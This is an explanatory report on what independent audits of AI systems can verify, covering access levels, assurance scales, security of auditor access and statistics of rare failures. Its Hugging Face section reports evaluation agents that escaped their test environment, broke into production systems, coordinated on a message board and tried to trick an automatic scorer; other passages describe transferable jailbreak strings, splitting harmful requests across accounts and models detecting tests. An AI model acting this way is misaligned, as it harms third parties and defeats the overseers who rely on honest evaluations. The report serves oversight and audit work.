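# What third-party audits of high-risk AI systems can and cannot verify

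## What an independent audit is, and the case for having one

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a body independent of a company examines that company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. The company, called the auditee, may have developed the system or may only use it. Companies make many claims about their AI that outsiders cannot check. They may say, for example, that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, that a chatbot will not help anyone build a weapon, or that engineers tested a model thoroughly before its release. An audit lets outsiders rely on someone who has examined these things.

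Red-teaming and provenance marks serve a similar purpose. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Auditors use it, and companies use it on their own products. Provenance marks show where a piece of content came from, including whether an AI system made it.

Demand for outside audits grew sharply in 2026. By early December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). AI auditing is a young field, and Krywko wrote in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

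### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far the auditee fulfils the audit criteria (as reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways). *The five elements*, guidance from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, sets out a more detailed scheme. The first element is three separate parties: a practitioner who gives the conclusion, a responsible party who answers for the information being examined, and the users who will rely on the report. The other four are an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report.

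An AI audit consists of a claim, criteria for judging it, evidence, and an opinion with a stated level of confidence. Suppose a vendor claims that its hiring tool treats women fairly. "Fairly" could mean many things, so the auditor needs a specific criterion, such as that the tool must recommend women at no less than four-fifths of the rate at which it recommends men. The evidence might be a year of applicants' records with the tool's scores. If the tool recommended 30% of the men and 27% of the women, the ratio is 0.9 and the tool passes. The auditor's opinion states this result and how much trust it deserves, which may be little if the vendor picked the records.

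The meaning of an audit result depends heavily on the criteria used. ICAEW says they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow an auditor to take them from published standards, the law, or the auditee's own policies. An audit against a company's own policy can find full compliance even if the policy is weak, and a reader who sees only the word "passed" will not know that the policy was weak.

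Accountants also distinguish between levels of confidence in an audit. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence, and the auditor states that the claim holds. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing that contradicts the claim. AI has no settled equivalent, though researchers have proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

### Who checks, and what they check

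A first-party check is a company's assessment of its own product. In *Going pro?*, a study of the AI assurance industry, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) call a check second-party if the assessor has a contract with the auditee, and third-party only if it has none. They add that the line is blurry in practice and that people often call both "independent". This report uses "third-party" more loosely, to include an outside body that the auditee pays, as companies pay their financial auditors, provided the body is otherwise independent. Whether it can stay independent while the auditee pays it is a separate question.

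*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI companies, distinguishes two activities that the word "audit" tends to conflate. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures or characterises a system or an organisation, whether or not the company has said anything about it. An auditor who only verifies depends on the company's choice of claims. If the company has never said anything about how it monitors experimental models, the auditor has nothing to verify, and the monitoring may still be poor. The paper therefore recommends that auditors do both.

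"High-risk" has two senses as well. The European Union's AI Act applies the term to a legal list of uses, many of which involve decisions about people, such as screening job applicants. In the ordinary sense, a high-risk AI system is any whose failure or misuse could seriously harm people. This includes frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability. Brundage and colleagues define these as models no more than a year behind the best. The auditor of a hiring tool has one use to examine and a fairly clear idea of what harm would look like. But people may use a frontier model for anything from writing software to getting medical advice, and no list of tests covers everything they will do with it.

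Provenance is the recorded origin and editing history of a file. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to content while creating it, and that a matching detector can find. A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean cases it wrongly flags, such as human-made photographs it labels as AI-generated, and its false negative rate is the share of cases it should flag but misses.

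### Five kinds of claim

People who ask for AI to be "verified" may want quite different claims checked, so it helps to sort those claims by the evidence that would settle them.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| What a system did on given tests | "The model refused 98% of the harmful requests in our test." | The test questions, the model's answers, a rerun by an outsider |
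| What it will do in use | "The model will refuse harmful requests from the public." | Test results, plus grounds for thinking that real use resembles the test; records of real use |
| What the company did | "We tested the model before release and restricted access to it." | Documents, system logs, interviews with staff |
| Where a piece of content came from | "An AI system generated this image." | A watermark or a signed record of the file's origin |
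| Whether the content is true | "The flood in this image happened last Tuesday." | Witnesses, reporting, other records |

Evidence for one of these claims may be weak evidence for another. A model can score well on a test and behave badly in use, because users try things the testers did not think of or because the model can detect that it is being tested. Knowing whether an image is AI-generated also doesn't establish whether it is accurate, since a real photograph of a flood can carry the wrong date and an AI-generated diagram can be correct.

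The methods differ too. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a prototype procedure for outside assessors, relies heavily on a matrix showing who was responsible for what, interview questions for each of those people, and a rubric that scores both the process and its results. These tools suit claims about what a company did, but to establish how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, someone has to put questions to the chatbot. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, points out that some harms become visible only over a long period, so audits that observe and measure a system at a given time miss them.

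### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online repository where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. The models ran as agents, taking long series of actions without a person approving each one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in a component of their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

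OpenAI did not notice that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the timeline from the company's post-mortem. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but did not yet know whose model was behind it, according to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

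OpenAI was unaware of the problem, so this case differs from the usual worry about self-assessment, which is that companies will hide bad news. The failure was in the company's conduct, specifically how it monitored its experiments. Tests of its public products would not have revealed this failure, because the models involved were in internal evaluation and lacked the safeguards OpenAI applies to released models.

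OpenAI then asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Platformer reported that three researchers studied the transcripts over six days and produced a 91-page analysis. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and found that 700 of those agents went on to take part in the attack. They also corrected early reports that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's answers. According to Forlini, the agents could already produce answers to any task by the time of the attack, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. A fix based on the early reports, such as hiding the benchmark's answers better, would not have addressed this.

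This is good evidence that outsiders with access can add something. But the exercise was limited, and it was closer to an accident investigation than an audit because there were no criteria to pass or fail. OpenAI restricted the researchers to events between 7 and 13 July, although activity leading up to the breach had begun in May. OpenAI's own report left out the instructions its staff had given the agents. Platformer noted that no law required the company to publish this level of detail.

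METR responded by calling for independently led investigations of all serious incidents of this kind. It had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions in a report two months earlier. Two days after OpenAI's admission, members of the House of Representatives went further and introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). By September, when a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents, state and federal legislators, the executive branch and the industry itself had all proposed plans for outside assessment (Center for Democracy and Technology, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, 2026).

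### The case for outside audits

The first argument is that a company deciding whether its model is safe enough to release also wants to release it before its competitors do. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early, as well as groupthink, the tendency of close teams to talk themselves out of doubts. They point to pre-release tests by the UK and US governments' AI institutes, which found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Aviation has a grimmer example in the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, where regulators had left too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

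Some of what an assessor needs to see ought to stay confidential, so companies can't simply publish everything. A detailed account of how a model's safeguards work would also help people get around them, and the same files may hold trade secrets or customers' data. Most people would gain little from publication anyway, because they lack the training to interpret material such as 1,300 agent transcripts. An auditor can read this material in confidence and publish a conclusion. The public still has to trust the auditor, so this is an improvement only if the auditor deserves more trust than the company.

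Independent audits would also help customers. A hospital, a bank and a government department considering the same model could each test it themselves, but this would be expensive and duplicate much of the work, and most organisations lack the skill to do it. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives this lack of skill as a main reason for wanting outside providers. It counted over 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024, but independent third-party firms made up a fairly small part of it. Insurers have a similar difficulty, and some exclude AI-related harm from their policies because they cannot estimate it. Brundage and colleagues argue that if buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the market rewards the careless one, which can make the same promises at lower cost.

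Finally, other industries already use independent audits. Financial auditors routinely see extremely sensitive records. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, to certify their goods because buyers avoid products without a trusted mark. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies keep changing their models, while an appliance stays the same after certification. AI auditing is also still mostly a plan. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not exist when they wrote, and that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, makes a more guarded case for outside assessments, saying they "may help" to build confidence "in appropriate contexts".

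### Objections and replies

Perhaps the most serious objection is that a bad audit is worse than none, because it makes people less careful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system of assessment could do more to protect AI companies than the public, and cites a New York City law on hiring tools that seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. Brundage and colleagues themselves estimate that even a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company alters its system. They reply that every audit opinion should state its scope and assumptions and should lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. That would help an insurer who reads the report more than someone who only sees a badge on a website.

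Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap". The public thinks an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors take on a more modest job. Enron and Wirecard collapsed after their accounts had passed audits, which showed how large the gap could be. The proposed remedy for AI is again clearer reporting, with a standard scale of confidence. This is worth having, but accountants have long had standard wording and the gap persists. It may well be wider for AI, because people easily hear "audited" as "safe", and safety is much vaguer than the accuracy of a balance sheet. Diakopoulos suggests a more realistic expectation, that audits produce information and it is up to the people who receive it to hold anyone to account.

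Audits also require money and scarce expertise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues accept that some of the cost will never go away, and that if only responsible companies pay it, they will be at a disadvantage. They propose matching the depth of the audit to the risk and getting nearly all companies to take part. Such wide participation is hard to achieve through goodwill alone, which is an argument for making audits compulsory or for large buyers to insist on them.

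Others think governments should do the checking. A public inspector takes no fee from the auditee, answers to voters and can have legal power to demand documents. Brundage and colleagues reply that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, that they adapt too slowly, and that concentrating oversight of AI in one institution is unwise. They propose that private bodies carry out the audits while governments set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligence, roughly as in finance. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Transluce, and so have an interest in the answer. But the think tank interface also supports dividing the work, and urges the EU to fund a private assessment market while exploring an expansion of government evaluation.

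The reply about expertise is weaker than it looks, because Brundage and colleagues' best evidence for outside testing comes from two government institutes. Governments also have an advantage in access that private auditors can get only from a contract or a law. METR and Redwood, for example, studied one week in July because OpenAI asked them to study that week.

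## What an auditor's access allows it to conclude

An auditor can vouch only for what it has examined, and the organization being audited usually decides what that is. Auditors describe their access to a model by how much of its internal workings they can see. To compare what each level of access allows an auditor to conclude, suppose a company says that its chatbot will not help anyone make a nerve agent.

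### From the public product to the company's files

With an ordinary user's account, an auditor can check how the chatbot answered a given request on a given day. One set of working instructions is enough to disprove the company's claim. But the auditor can't measure how often the chatbot refuses, because usage limits keep the number of requests small and the company may change the product between requests. Brundage and colleagues mention providers that switched to weaker models at busy times without telling evaluators.

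Black-box access means seeing only a system's inputs and outputs. The public product fits this definition too, but evaluators usually mean access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send thousands of requests under fixed settings. With an API, the auditor can rerun the company's own test and check a figure such as "the model refused 98% of these requests". The auditor still can't tell whether the model declined a request or a separate filter blocked it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an outsider cannot study these parts separately. The difference matters because, if only the filter was blocking a request, the model may comply once someone gets around the filter.

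Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, which may include the probabilities it gives to each possible next word or its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering). If the chain of thought ends in a refusal, the auditor knows that the refusal did not come from a filter. The probabilities help show whether a dangerous answer was almost as likely as the refusal. Neither shows whether the model still has the knowledge to make the nerve agent, since training may have taught it to refuse without removing that knowledge.

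White-box access gives the auditor the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The auditor can then test a claim that dangerous knowledge has been removed by fine-tuning a copy of the model, which means training it a little further, on a few harmful examples and checking whether the knowledge comes back. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which this kind of fine-tuning undid almost all of a model's safety training. If the knowledge doesn't come back, the result supports the company's claim but doesn't prove it. The weights also don't show whether engineers tested the model before release, or whether a version without safeguards is running elsewhere in the company.

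To check a company's account of what it did, an auditor needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access: documents, source code, training data and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues add incident reports, minutes of meetings, computing logs and interviews with staff. If a release checklist, the system logs and the engineers' accounts all agree, the auditor can conclude that the company followed its release procedure. The auditor can also use computing logs to check whether the declared training runs account for the work the company's chips did. However, the records may be incomplete, even if the auditor has read a great many of them.

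Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds, so an auditor may interview many employees without having any access to the model's weights. Researchers also use the labels inconsistently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as outside-the-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) allows it at the grey-box level. Readers therefore learn little from the term "grey-box audit" unless the auditor lists the access it had.

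### Is black-box access enough?

The current debate about access goes back to Casper and colleagues' paper. When they wrote it, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied on black-box access and a few published documents. Some in the industry approved of this. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google had said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

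Casper and colleagues' basic objection is that a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. Testing from outside can find failures, but without further assumptions no finite number of tests can rule them out. An auditor with the weights can at least search more efficiently, by calculating how small changes to a request would affect the chance of a forbidden answer and keeping the changes that raise it. The resulting requests often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to type them. They are a practical concern because researchers have developed such strings on openly available models and then used them successfully against GPT-4 and Claude 2. This also weakens the argument slightly, because it shows that outsiders can sometimes get the benefits of white-box access by using another model.

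Casper and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that looking inside a model can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Without access to the model's internals, the auditor can only try many conversations and look for signs of flattery. With access, the auditor can also test whether a user's politics can be read from the model's internal state. If they can't, the model is unlikely to be adapting to them. This would be stronger evidence than many conversations with no signs of flattery, but it depends on the auditor's tools being good enough to find the information if it is there. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

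Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give more weight to black-box access. They regard it as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. It also works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They add that black-box results reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is true only if the company gives the public the same system the auditor tested and the model does not behave differently when it detects a test.

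The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked, and Diakopoulos likewise argues that access should match the scope of the audit. To check whether a hiring tool recommends women at four-fifths of the rate for men, an auditor needs a fair sample of applicants and the tool's scores, and the weights would add little. The weights are close to essential for checking whether a stolen copy of a model would be dangerous. In both cases, Casper and colleagues seem right in their more modest conclusion that auditors should always disclose what access they had.

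### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on this relation between access and confidence. Each level in the table also includes the access listed in the rows above it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, including reasoning text and probabilities; filters the auditor can switch off; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; document review; interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots done |
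| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; safety documentation; records of decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Rerunning a sample of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checks for models that underperform on purpose; comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; any system, process or decision the auditor asks for | Automated monitoring of models and computing use; research on the models' inner workings; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
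| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; physical facilities; full access for several independently chosen teams | Unannounced inspections; taking sample chips apart to look for tampering; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the monitoring system itself | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. It can find dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests, and obvious discrepancies between the company's policies and its documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, so it can also catch negligence and cherry-picked test results. It still assumes that its samples are representative and that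 the company is not actively deceiving it.

Auditors at higher levels are more likely to detect a secret training run. At AAL-1 and AAL-2 they would probably miss it, because they see only the systems and records they ask about or that the company mentions. At AAL-3 they should notice a major run if the computing records are good enough. AAL-4 is meant to expose even fairly small runs, and its auditors assume that the company will cheat at every opportunity. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties and think it could one day support an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

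The lower levels can therefore catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues judged the two higher levels not yet feasible, so no audit available when they wrote could rule out that a company was lying. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

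The scale measures how much to trust an audit's conclusion, so an auditor could reach very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The levels reflect the considered opinion of specialists, and nobody has yet tested whether AAL-2 audits catch problems that AAL-1 audits miss.

### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call treating one part as representative of the whole an abstraction error, and they describe four kinds.

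Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible model and overlooking the others. An audit of OpenAI's public chatbot, for example, would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Configuration drift happens when the company changes the system around the model. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot that can only write text, and a month later the company lets it browse the web and run programs. The weights are the same, but the chatbot can now do things that the auditor never tested. Relaxing a filter or changing the background instructions could have a similar effect.

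An auditor who tests one conversation at a time will also miss harmful requests split across several. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack when asked outright, but complete every part of it when a user divides the attack into harmless-looking tasks and sends them from several accounts. Researchers first demonstrated this technique, and it was later found in real misuse.

The last kind is a mismatch between security boundaries. A company may protect its public API with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but store the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. An auditor who tests the API will find good security, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those protections. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

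Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This scope fits the examples, but it makes audits much larger and harder to finish.

### What auditors get in practice

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks for an assessment, and often only days. Evaluators almost never saw training data or a model's internals. Some companies would not promise to keep the evaluators' test questions out of future training, which could make those questions unreliable for later audits. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. They estimated that specialist evaluation bodies had a few hundred people in total.

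Access has improved since then, at least for METR. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved more direct access to non-public information than earlier outside evaluations. OpenAI also released transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". These changes are voluntary and concern a few evaluators at a few companies, so they are little evidence of what a typical evaluator gets.

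### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it sets out its arguments about how dangerous its models are. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the section of the August 2026 report on models that can automate research and development. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data for the review. Judged by access alone, the review looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1.

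METR accepted the main conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it questioned another judgement, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A simple "pass" would have left out this second point, which matters for what the company should do next.

The public can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could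 and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't retrace the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgement.

METR could not settle every question for itself either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Anthropic describes the purpose of deep access as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. An auditor that closes this gap will still not know what the company doesn't know, unless it can run new tests. METR also worked from material that Anthropic had shared, and reading that material cannot by itself show that nothing relevant is missing.

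Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) conducted a lighter review, also for METR, titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its argument followed from the facts it presented but had to take Anthropic's word for the facts themselves. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same limit in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), noting that documents show how a company intends its safeguards to work but not how they perform under stress.

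Anthropic could have vetoed the lighter review but redacted nothing from it, while the deeper assessment lost most of its best evidence to redactions. When reviewers see little secret information, their reports contain little to redact, so a reader who takes redactions as a sign of a weak audit would wrongly trust the lighter review more.

Reviewers with access to non-public material can still disagree with the company. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Using non-public material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR's finding was about the argument, and the risk itself may still have been low.

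### Giving access without losing the model

The main objection to deep access is that secrets may leak. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without filters or monitoring. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights were leaked on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Leaks could also help a competitor or a foreign government build a similar model.

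Hurel and colleagues compared the security risks of different kinds of access for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, and 39 experts contributed, including some from AI companies. The risks included theft of the model, tampering, stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an audit ends. The taskforce rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an intruder could remove safety controls or plant a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Sending queries was among the least dangerous, though an attacker can collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real incidents they cite did not involve auditors.

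These ratings create a problem for auditors because fine-tuning, the direct way to check whether dangerous knowledge is gone, requires permission to change the model. One answer is to let auditors fine-tune only in a sandbox, a sealed environment. This removes most of the danger if the altered copy never leaves the sandbox and never serves the public.

Casper and colleagues propose a broader version of this idea, which they call de facto white-box access. The auditor could develop its analysis on a mock model, then send it to the company's servers and receive the results without ever holding the weights. An auditor might still be able to reconstruct the weights through a carefully chosen series of requests, so someone would have to rule on disputed requests. The technology is also immature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system in which neither side can see the other's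 secrets, but Brundage and colleagues report that it had run only on small models that were not in commercial use.

AI auditors could instead work on the company's premises, on its computers and under confidentiality agreements. Other fields have similar arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and companies considering a merger let selected outsiders study confidential files in controlled "clean rooms". Hurel and colleagues recommend further controls such as hardware security keys, logs of every session and passwords that expire automatically. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater security risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

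These measures will not remove the risk, but companies already accept similar risks with their own staff and financial auditors. The objection therefore supports putting conditions on deep access much more than it supports refusing it. It is strongest for the weights of the most capable models, because a single leak could be irreversible. It is much weaker for interviews, minutes and test results, which are often what an auditor needs to find out what a company did.

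It is harder to agree on who decides how much access is enough. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and should first prove that they can protect it. Hurel and colleagues also want evaluators to request only what their task requires. This works well when the task is to verify one specific claim, but badly when the auditor is looking for problems nobody has described yet, because neither side can know in advance which file will matter. At AAL-3 the auditor has authority to examine anything, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum set by the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest quick independent mediation of such disputes. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can when a client withholds its records.

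## What test results show about the system in use

An auditor with good access can establish how a system performed in a test, but most readers want to know how it will behave in use. To predict that, the auditor has to assume that there were enough tests, that they were similar enough to real use, that the company gives users the same model the auditor tested, and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

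### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 harmful requests and the chatbot refuses all of them. It may still fail occasionally in use. The auditor can calculate how high the true failure rate could be before a test with no failures became unlikely.

Let p be the chance that the chatbot fails on any one request. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of p that would make a clean run a 5% fluke:

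(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. At any higher failure rate, the system would pass every test less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for samples of more than 30.

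| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But an auditor who wants to rule out a failure rate of one in a million needs about 3 million trials without a failure. Few tests are nearly that large. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day.

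The calculation also assumes that auditors detect every failure. They often use a second AI model to grade the answers because there are too many for people to read. If that model misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Independent trials can be hard to obtain. An auditor might reach 3,000 trials by writing 100 requests and sending each one 30 times. Suppose one request in every thousand is of a kind that always gets through. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 100 requests is of that kind, and repeating them will not reveal it. For failures of this sort, the test contains only 100 independent trials, so the bound on the failure rate is 3% rather than 0.1%.

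### When tests do not resemble real use

The rule of three covers only requests drawn from the same mix as the test. If real users ask in ways the testers did not think of, the bound does not apply to those requests, and more trials of the same type will not help.

The UK's AI Security Institute studied whether AI systems disclose that they are AI. It collected questions written by people, placed them in realistic scenarios and tested them on 17 text models and 6 speech models. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. People's questions were also far more diverse than machine-written ones, and only 31% of people asked about identity directly when the situation was ambiguous. An auditor who had tested only direct, machine-written questions would have measured a disclosure rate that applies to a minority of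 real conversations.

A deployer's settings also affect how a model behaves. In the same study, a single instruction not to reveal that it was an AI cut disclosure to below 30% even in the best models. An audit of a model under its default instructions therefore doesn't establish how it will behave in another company's product.

Some tests exaggerate the failure rate instead. Anthropic advises caution about the frequencies it reports from a deliberate search for interesting failures, because the scenarios often contain details tailored to the models its researchers were working with. A different model might fail just as often in a slightly different scenario that nobody tried. Such a search, like red-teaming, can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

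### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones and colleagues offer a method that partly avoids the need for millions of trials. The rule of three counts each trial only as a success or a failure, so it ignores how close a model came to answering a request it refused. A model may refuse two requests but have been much closer to answering one than the other.

They therefore measure what they call a request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives the forbidden kind of answer to that request. The auditor can estimate it by sending the request many times. Reading the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer takes much less computation, but it requires more than ordinary black-box access. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so they try to predict how high those probabilities will be.

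Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests rises in a regular pattern as the set grows. If p is that probability, −ln(p) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of requests increases tenfold. They fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests succeeds once in 9 million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 3,000. If p is the success rate, −ln(p) falls from 16 to 8, so it halves when the number of requests grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore 4 for the worst of 10,000 requests, or about one success in 55 attempts, and 2 for the worst of 100,000, or about one in 7. An auditor who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have seen only refusals.

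To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used small samples to predict the results of large ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast the risk from the worst request, the method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they could lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

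An estimate within a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is still far more informative than "no failures in 900 trials". A larger limitation is that the method assumes test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who do not adapt, whereas real attackers change their approach when something fails. The study also used models from 2024 and mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful text as a stand-in for useful help. A company can make its tests more realistic by drawing requests from a trial release to a small group of users, but people's habits may change afterwards.

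### Comparing outputs to identify a model

Even a perfect test is of little use to the public if the company has one model audited and serves another, whether to save money or by mistake. Checking the model's identity can catch this, but it may miss later changes to the instructions or filters around the model.

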